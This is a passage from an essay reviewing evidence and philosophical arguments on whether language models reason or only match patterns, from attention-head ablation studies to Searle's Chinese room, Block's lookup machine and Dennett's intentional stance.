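Some of these answers may not be mistakes. A listener normally assumes that a speaker mentions the stove for a reason, so "Ali turns on the stove" can suggest that Ali is about to heat the stew. But that wouldn't explain why coffee produced such different answers, unless people read the scene differently depending on what was in it, which is close to what Studdiford and Lupyan claim.

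The 46 language models tended to do poorly on the same questions. Gemma-4-12b matched people most closely. Its results across question types had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, although it was right only 61% of the time. Simple measures of how often words occur together didn't account for the resemblance.

Studdiford and Lupyan made small changes to each scene to find the source of the human-like answers. Some changes altered the relation that determines the answer, such as "north of" to "south of", and others altered an irrelevant detail, such as a painting to a mountain. They patched in activity from the changed scenes one attention head at a time, and could then tell which heads were more sensitive to the relation and which to the irrelevant content.

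The researchers then switched off attention heads of each kind. Without the content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads chosen at random. This pattern held on average across 15 models, and the content-sensitive heads also contributed more to accuracy.

This is good evidence that those models rely on content-specific computation for everyday questions. It is weaker evidence about people, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and researchers can't check by switching off parts of a volunteer's brain. Backup heads may also have hidden some of what the relation-sensitive heads do.

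The most accurate models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human average, and they avoided many of the mistakes people make. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have learned which abstractions suit a task, rather than becoming more abstract in general. This is a guess, because they had no access to the models' internals.

### Nonsense words

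Language models can sometimes succeed despite changes in wording. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the meaningful words in a text with made-up ones but kept the grammar, word endings and small words like "the". In one unpublished story, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Given the surrounding passage, which was also mostly nonsense, a model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair".

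No model could have looked this up, since the made-up words were random and the story wasn't public. The model has to find a meaning that fits all the sentences at once. A single clue can greatly narrow the possible meanings. One text came from an online post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 first read it as a post about the seasoning MSG. When the researchers put back one real word, "Netherlands", o3 produced a post about Dutch smoked beef that was otherwise almost the same as the original.

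The mistakes show the limits of the method. In a sports story, the model turned "seven years of relative mediocrity" into earlier seasons of steady growth, nearly the opposite. It had supplied what such stories often contain. The paper relies mainly on selected examples, with a full set of results still to come. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that a model only reacts to familiar words, because nearly all of those words were missing. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

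### Competence and performance

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also mention that nearly all the adults they have tested can define an even number, yet people often take 798 to be odd. They know the rule but are distracted by the two odd digits. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, many researchers would describe this as a gap between competence, which is what someone can do in principle, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion.

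A defender of language models can use the same distinction between competence and performance. A model that writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but makes mistakes when listing the moves may still have the competence. Critics who accept this explanation for people's errors need a reason to reject it for machines.

Without further evidence, though, the same excuse could be made for any failure by any system. Careless slips should be irregular, but in Studdiford and Lupyan's study, people in a second group tended to repeat their earlier mistake when they saw a question again, and some defended it in writing. Still, a fixed habit can interfere in the same way every time. The preference for safe play did this in Leela's chess network, and weakening it often brought back the winning move. The equivalent test for people is to offer more time, paper or a hint, and see whether they then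 find the right answer.

Performance can exceed competence as well. A model that remembers the riddle about Friday gives a perfect answer without having worked anything out.

A fair test therefore needs people and machines to do the same problems under similar conditions, including time to think and the chance to check their work. Researchers have to confirm beforehand that every problem can be solved and has one defensible answer. The altered versions should be no harder than the originals for a solver who uses the right method, so removing a trick from a riddle is a better change than adding disks to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each solver should also try several versions, to separate a real drop in scores from ordinary variation. The altered medical exam questions do not meet the first requirement, because no physicians took them.

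A model that has learned enough patterns could pass such a test without reasoning in any demanding sense, because the altered problems would be familiar too. DeepSeek-R1's 90% on the everyday scenes could come from a better model of cause and effect or from a larger stock of content-specific associations. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat Studdiford and Lupyan's work on the weaker models with the strongest ones.

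## Arguments that no pattern matcher could reason

Test scores and patching experiments provide evidence about whether particular systems reason. Some philosophers argue without such evidence that no pattern matcher could reason, however good its answers. They base their arguments on what a program is, how engineers train it, or what reasoning requires.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, readers say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants, and some enthusiasts concluded that the programs understood the stories.

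Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. A rulebook in English tells him which symbols to hand out when other symbols come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. The people outside call the symbols they give him stories and questions, and the ones he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument goes like this:

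1. Someone who knows no Chinese could run any program for answering questions in Chinese, by following its rules.
2. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, this person would understand Chinese.
3. He doesn't understand a word of it.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't depend on pattern matching. The rulebook could consist of strict logic, so if the argument shows that language models can't reason, it shows the same about MYCIN and every theorem prover. Nor does the argument rule out thinking machines in general, since Searle thinks that the brain is a machine and that another machine with the same causal powers could think.

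The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

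Searle's response to the systems reply assumes that nothing in the man's head could understand Chinese unless the man did. If he memorised AlphaZero's weights instead and worked out its moves by arithmetic, he might have no idea that the numbers were about chess, yet the calculation would still compare future positions and choose a good move. His ignorance is therefore weak evidence about what the calculation does. Searle also objects, fairly, that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. The systems reply weakens his argument but doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

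Searle's argument supports a conclusion about reasoning only with the added premise that nothing can reason about a subject without understanding it. Searle seems to accept something like this, because he describes the English speaker as "making various inferences from the content of the story", whereas he says the Chinese system knows only that one squiggle follows another.

The premise that reasoning requires understanding is doubtful. A student who is told that all blickets are wugs and that this thing is a blicket can conclude that it is a wug without knowing what either word means. The man in Searle's Chinese room does much the same. His rule is that if one shape comes in, another goes out, so when he sees the first shape he hands over the second, which is modus ponens applied to shapes. Searle could answer that the student and the man at least understand "all" and "if", whereas a computer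 understands nothing. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a mind can follow a rule of logic because the rule is part of its architecture, whether or not it understands the rule. Reasoning about hamburgers seems to require some internal state that stands for hamburgers, but that is a weaker requirement than understanding.

Searle used the same thought experiment in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at "Jeopardy!". His Wall Street Journal article, which the blog post *Just FYI* quotes, had the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". The headline is true but proves little about reasoning. A contestant who left before the host read the scores could have worked out her answers without knowing that she had won. Searle mainly argues that Watson didn't understand the questions.

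According to MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), Watson used several retrieval methods, including simple keyword searching, and then weighed thousands of candidate answers against one another. In the category "U.S. Cities", it once answered "Toronto". The researcher Boris Katz took such mistakes as a sign that Watson had nothing like human cognition. His argument depends on the mistakes, whereas Searle's Chinese room argument would count against Watson even if it had never given a wrong answer.

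### A machine that looks up every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in that time and in which at least one party always replies sensibly. The team might base the sensible replies on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After each later sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

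1. A machine that only looked up prepared replies could respond sensibly to anything anyone typed.
2. Such a machine would have no intelligence of its own.
3. So the ability to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason, so the argument applies directly to reasoning. He says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

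Critics may object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by performance. He answers with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does well by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, we can't judge his chess ability from these games, and we reach that conclusion without redefining any word. Block also doesn't require a machine to work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour.

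A rough count shows how large the table would have to be. At 40 words a minute, a typist produces 2,400 words in an hour. Suppose, very conservatively, that only two words are possible at each point. The number of conversations is then

$$2^{2400}\approx 10^{722}$$

Block also describes a smaller version, which stores only one reply to each remark. If the person and the machine each contribute half of the words, only the person's 1,200 words vary. The table still needs 2<sup>1200</sup>, or about 10<sup>361</sup>, entries, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

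The fact that nobody could build this machine doesn't refute Block, because he claims that sensible behaviour and intelligence are different things, and an imaginary case is enough to show this. But the number of entries the table needs does affect what we can conclude about real machines. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. Even with one bit per entry and two choices for each word, a table would fill the model once the person had typed about 44 words. A model that replies sensibly to long and varied conversations must therefore build its replies from parts it reuses. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some training text word for word but have limited capacity to do so.

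The count doesn't rule out tables for small tasks. There are only a million subtraction problems with numbers from 0 to 999, so Llama3-8B, with its eight billion weights, might have had room to store all the answers. Researchers needed ablation to show that the model uses rules of thumb that each cover many problems. A system too small to hold a table isn't necessarily a reasoner, either. A large collection of rules of thumb can be very compact, and Block says little about what a machine needs beyond a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps including general principles of learning and problem solving.

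The story of Jones is probably closer to what worries people about language models. Much of what a model writes repeats what people have already worked out, and to that extent its performance reflects their intelligence. We can then ask Block's question about each answer separately. A model is like Jones when it recites the solution to a famous riddle, but not when it solves a problem nobody had solved before, because there is no existing answer for it to copy.

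### Trained only to predict

The most common argument against language models is about their training:

1. Engineers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. A system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict them.
3. Predicting tokens isn't reasoning.
4. So the model doesn't reason.

*Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025) discusses a version of this argument from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. Shanahan says that when somebody asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands, they are really asking which word is most likely to follow that text, given the statistics of the training data. On this view, the answer "Amsterdam" is about words, and there is no need to talk about what the model knows about geography.

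Millière and Buckner call the second premise the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. The premise is incomplete even as a history of training, because prediction is only the first stage. The more serious mistake is to treat the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it doesn't follow that people do nothing except reproduce.

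The argument also uses "predict" in two senses. If it means producing probabilities for the next token, the second premise is close to true, but the third is not, because a program could reason its way to those probabilities. If it means consulting word frequencies, the third premise is plausible, but the second is false. *How important is language for human-like intelligence* (Lupyan et al., 2026) illustrates the difference. A model needs very little to learn that "morning" often follows "Good", but sufficiently large models trained on enough text learn the language itself.

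Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that an argument of this kind must show that explaining a model's output by its training rules out explaining it by reasoning, and that the training explanation is the better one. They doubt that the two explanations usually conflict. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical task. A model might fail to learn logic from such examples, but the training goal doesn't prevent it from doing so. Similarly, explaining what a person does in terms of brain cells doesn't normally rule out explaining it in terms of the person's reasons.

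They also complain that "it just predicts the next token" fits any output. It explains right and wrong answers equally well, and only after the fact. The hypothesis that a model has a general ability to reason is easier to test, because it implies that the model will succeed on other problems of the same kind.

The critic can make the weaker claim that training doesn't favor a general procedure over a shortcut that predicts the training data equally well. Wu and colleagues' transformer relied on such a shortcut for much of its training. Training history is therefore a reason to test for shortcuts, although it can't show in advance that the tests will find them. In some cases, training also offers a rival explanation for output that seems to show thought or experience. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's reports of conscious experience may be fully explained by the many such reports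 in its training text. The same caution applies when a model writes that it has thought carefully about a problem.

### A fixed map from text to probabilities

Højer bases his case on what a trained model is:

1. A trained language model is a fixed function, which takes a limited stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token.
2. Neither the model's architecture nor its training goal forces that function to obey the rules of logic.
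3. So what looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in the function, and no explicit logical mechanism produces it.

The first premise is true, at least if we ignore the tools and other programs that people attach to a model. Mathematicians call such a function a Markov kernel. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the present state, which here is the text the model can currently read.

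The conclusion doesn't follow, because two programs can be the same kernel and still work differently. Suppose a program has to read three binary digits and print "odd" or "even", depending on the number of 1s. One program stores all eight possible inputs with their answers. Another starts with a switch set to "even" and flips it at every 1. Both give the right word a probability of one, so they are the same kernel, but only the second uses a general procedure. With 1,000 digits, the first program would need to store about 10<sup>301</sup> inputs, while the second would still need only its switch.

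A pattern matcher's function being fixed does not rule out reasoning. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a fixed table of instructions that determines what it writes and where it moves next. By applying such a table repeatedly, the machine can carry out any algorithm, including the rules of logic, because each step changes what it reads at the next one. A language model that writes out intermediate results also changes its next input, though its memory is limited.

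Højer's second, more substantial premise is that nothing guarantees a model will treat two logically equivalent prompts alike. Models often don't. He proposes to measure this by the distance between a model's answer probabilities on the original prompt and on a reworded version. If "yes" falls from 90% to 70% and "no" rises from 10% to 30%, the distance is 0.2. A system that followed a rule of logic perfectly would always score zero.

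However, a model may still learn a rule that nobody built into it. Nothing in the design of Wu and colleagues' transformer forced it to follow chains of variables, but it learned a procedure that works for any letter and digit. If reasoning required a guarantee of consistency, people wouldn't qualify either. Højer grants that real transformers are far more expressive than simple Markov models, and that writing out steps extends what they can compute, but argues that the model is still only optimising its predictions. This repeats the argument from training. His research plan is more promising than his argument. He wants to train small transformers on data whose logical structure he controls, and then study what they compute.

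### The taking condition applied to machines

Boghossian's condition, that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, leads to another argument:

1. To reason, a system must take its premises to support its conclusion.
2. Only a system with beliefs can do that.
3. Language models have no beliefs.
4. So language models can't reason.

Many philosophers reject the first premise because it excludes animals and unconscious thought. Those who accept it still have to defend the third. Millière and Buckner describe one proposal for recognising a belief inside a model. The internal state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other such states, be readable by the same method whatever the subject, and guide what the model writes. Current methods don't find states that meet these conditions. When researchers trained probes to recognise true statements and tested them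 on the negations of those statements, the probes did worse than guessing. They had apparently learned a surface feature, such as whether a statement was a simple positive sentence like those in an encyclopedia. The model may still have beliefs that the probes missed. But models also change their answers when the wording changes, which would be odd if they had settled beliefs.

Boghossian says that taking doesn't require a thought about one's own thoughts, so an experimenter could look for a fairly simple internal state, one that is active when a premise bears on a conclusion and inactive when the prompt removes the connection. Suppressing this state should stop the model from drawing the conclusion, even though the model still represents the premise. Finding such a state would be an important result, but it wouldn't satisfy Boghossian, who also requires a reasoner that others can hold responsible.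 Experiments on networks can't determine whether responsibility belongs in the definition of reasoning.

Kelly also denies that a language model occupies "the epistemic position of a reasoner", though he thinks "pattern matching" is a poor description of how such models work. He argues that training preserves the way people write when they cite evidence, but loses the connection between a particular claim and the evidence for it. A model can therefore write "as the records show" when the sentence is not based on any records. This describes many invented references well. It fits less well when the evidence is in the prompt, such as when a model reads documents returned by a search engine, because researchers can then change a document and see whether the answer changes.

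### Thinking only about words

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer an argument with only two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it isn't rational.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

Stoljar and Zhang argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, and that it is not rational. It follows that ChatGPT does not think. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains that, in this argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by saying that ChatGPT's beliefs, if it had any, would be about patterns among words. If it believed that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" and concluded that Paris is the capital of France, it would be confusing words with the things they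 stand for, like someone who tried to work out a city's size from the number of letters in its name. On their view, ChatGPT would make this mistake nearly all the time.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. Being irrational means making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and making inferences is thinking, so an irrational machine would be a thinking machine. A teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong still accepts that the student made one. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that the main accounts of inference also count incorrect inferences as inferences. On Buckner's account, for instance, a lioness who has learned that giraffes get stuck in a sandy riverbed still makes an inference if she attacks on a morning when the sand is slightly too thin to hold one and gets kicked.

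This doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang. They allow for ordinary mistakes, and their premise concerns a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. The lioness is usually right about riverbeds, which is a large part of why her mistake that morning looks like a failed inference. If no creature's "inferences" were ever correct, it would be hard to say what made them inferences.

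The second premise is easier to attack. Stoljar and Zhang concede that ChatGPT's conclusions might be about words too. In that case its inferences could be correct, and it would think rationally, but only about a very narrow subject. They regard this as little comfort, but it would defeat the claim that ChatGPT can't think at all.

The patterns a network learns may also concern more than symbols. Millière and Buckner give two conditions for an internal state to represent something. First, the state must carry information about that thing, and the system must use the information. Second, the state must be able to misrepresent, so there has to be something it is supposed to represent. Othello-GPT came to represent a board from the names of moves alone, so learning from symbols doesn't limit a network to facts about which symbol follows which.

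Othello is a small, closed world, so extending a result from Othello to hamburgers takes further argument. Training a model to predict text seems to give its states only the function of tracking text. Millière and Buckner report a proposal that later training changes this, because people reward answers for factual accuracy and so select for states that track the facts. On that view, a model could represent the world without a camera or a body.

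A related dispute is about whether the words a model produces mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. Their opponents often appeal to the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that a name refers to a person through a chain of earlier uses, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about that person. A model trained on human writing might belong to the same chain. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as others had, so his theory alone doesn't remove the problem of intentions.

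### Association in place of inference

Gottlieb and colleagues don't conclude that language models reason. They think that if the models think at all, they probably only associate:

1. If repetition or reward can change a mental step, but reasons can't, the step is probably an association.
2. Repetition and reward can change a language model's steps, but reasons can't.
3. So its steps are probably associations.

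Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that poison caused the vomiting. The association weakens if she keeps smelling lutefisk without getting sick (psychologists call this extinction) or if something pleasant regularly comes with the smell (counterconditioning).

They compare further training on text to the extinction of a conditioned response. A model that has read only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously" until it has read enough ordinary text to write "peacefully" instead. Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, since low scores gradually stop a model from telling users that their question is stupid. Changing the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words affects everything it writes, so they don't count that as changing any particular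 step.

The remaining case is conversation, which Gottlieb and colleagues admit is the trickiest. People often change a model's conclusions by telling it something new, without changing its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that this change is rational. But if a clinic's staff tell a model that today's patients are actors in make-up, and it stops diagnosing shingles, it has done what a physician making inferences would do. The model's weights still link blisters with shingles, but this isn't decisive, because the physician also keeps her general belief about blisters.

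The evidence on how often models do this is mixed. In paired cases where the findings had changed, GPT-5 repeated its first diagnosis about half the time, as an association would, and gave a different one in the rest. Gottlieb and colleagues also cite evidence that transformers lack a hallmark of sentence-like thought, the ability to bind variables to values. Wu and colleagues' transformer does bind them, at least in short programs. Gottlieb and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this point, but the example shows the risk of generalising about all transformers from those researchers have examined so far.

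### People match patterns too

Defenders of language models have general arguments of their own. The most popular points to people:

1. People often rely on learned patterns, and make mistakes because of them.
2. People can reason.
3. So relying on learned patterns doesn't show that a system can't reason.

People make errors by association, but nobody infers from these errors that people can only associate. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and earlier or smaller language models often made the same mistake. People who study a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" will also confidently remember seeing "sleep", much as a model states something false because it fits the topic.

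The argument is sound and refutes the claim that pattern matching and reasoning exclude each other, but it doesn't show that language models reason. Image classifiers and junk mail filters also rely on learned patterns and make mistakes because of them, so a system can share this weakness with people without having their abilities.

We also already have strong reasons to think that people can reason, so when someone overlooks Moses, we look for a special explanation, such as haste. We are still trying to establish whether a language model has that general ability, so a failure on a simple variation should make us less confident that it does. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this, and ask only that critics first rule out other causes of the failure. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as three tokens, without direct access to its letters.

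### Treating a chess program as a player

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a way to predict a machine's behavior without asking what goes on inside it, which he called the intentional stance. To predict a chess program's next move, we assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will do what makes sense. This works much better than tracing its circuits, which is usually hopeless.

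1. A system has beliefs and goals, and acts for reasons, if treating it as though it does reliably predicts its behaviour.
2. Treating a chess program this way reliably predicts its play.
3. So the chess program acts for reasons.

Van Dijk defends a similar approach to language models. We cannot observe other people's mental states, but we attribute them because doing so lets us predict behaviour without studying the brain. If this also works for a machine, he sees no need to ask further whether its understanding is "real".

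One objection to Dennett's intentional stance is that it counts almost everything as a reasoner. We could predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is too cold. Searle considers such talk a metaphor, which comes naturally because our tools serve our own purposes. Dennett's defenders can reply that the stance adds almost nothing for a thermostat, since a one-line description of the switch predicts it just as well, but that for a strong chess program the alternative is to calculate millions of positions. This reply makes reasoning a matter of degree that depends partly on what other methods of prediction we have.

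Block's machine is a harder case. Treating it as Aunt Bertha would predict its conversation extremely well, and no simpler description would help the person typing. On Dennett's view, it seems to have her beliefs and reasons, although it only looks up what the programmers wrote. A defender can accept that result or point out that such a machine is physically impossible and that any real system with the same abilities would have to work differently. The second answer is reasonable, but it concedes that the internal workings matter.

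Critics of the intentional stance tend to overlook one of its advantages, which is that its predictions can fail. If KataGo knew the rules and acted sensibly on them, it would save a ring of stones that any competent amateur could see was in danger, but it often doesn't. In the puzzles where Leela's network drops a winning sacrifice for a quiet move, the stance wrongly predicts the sacrifice.
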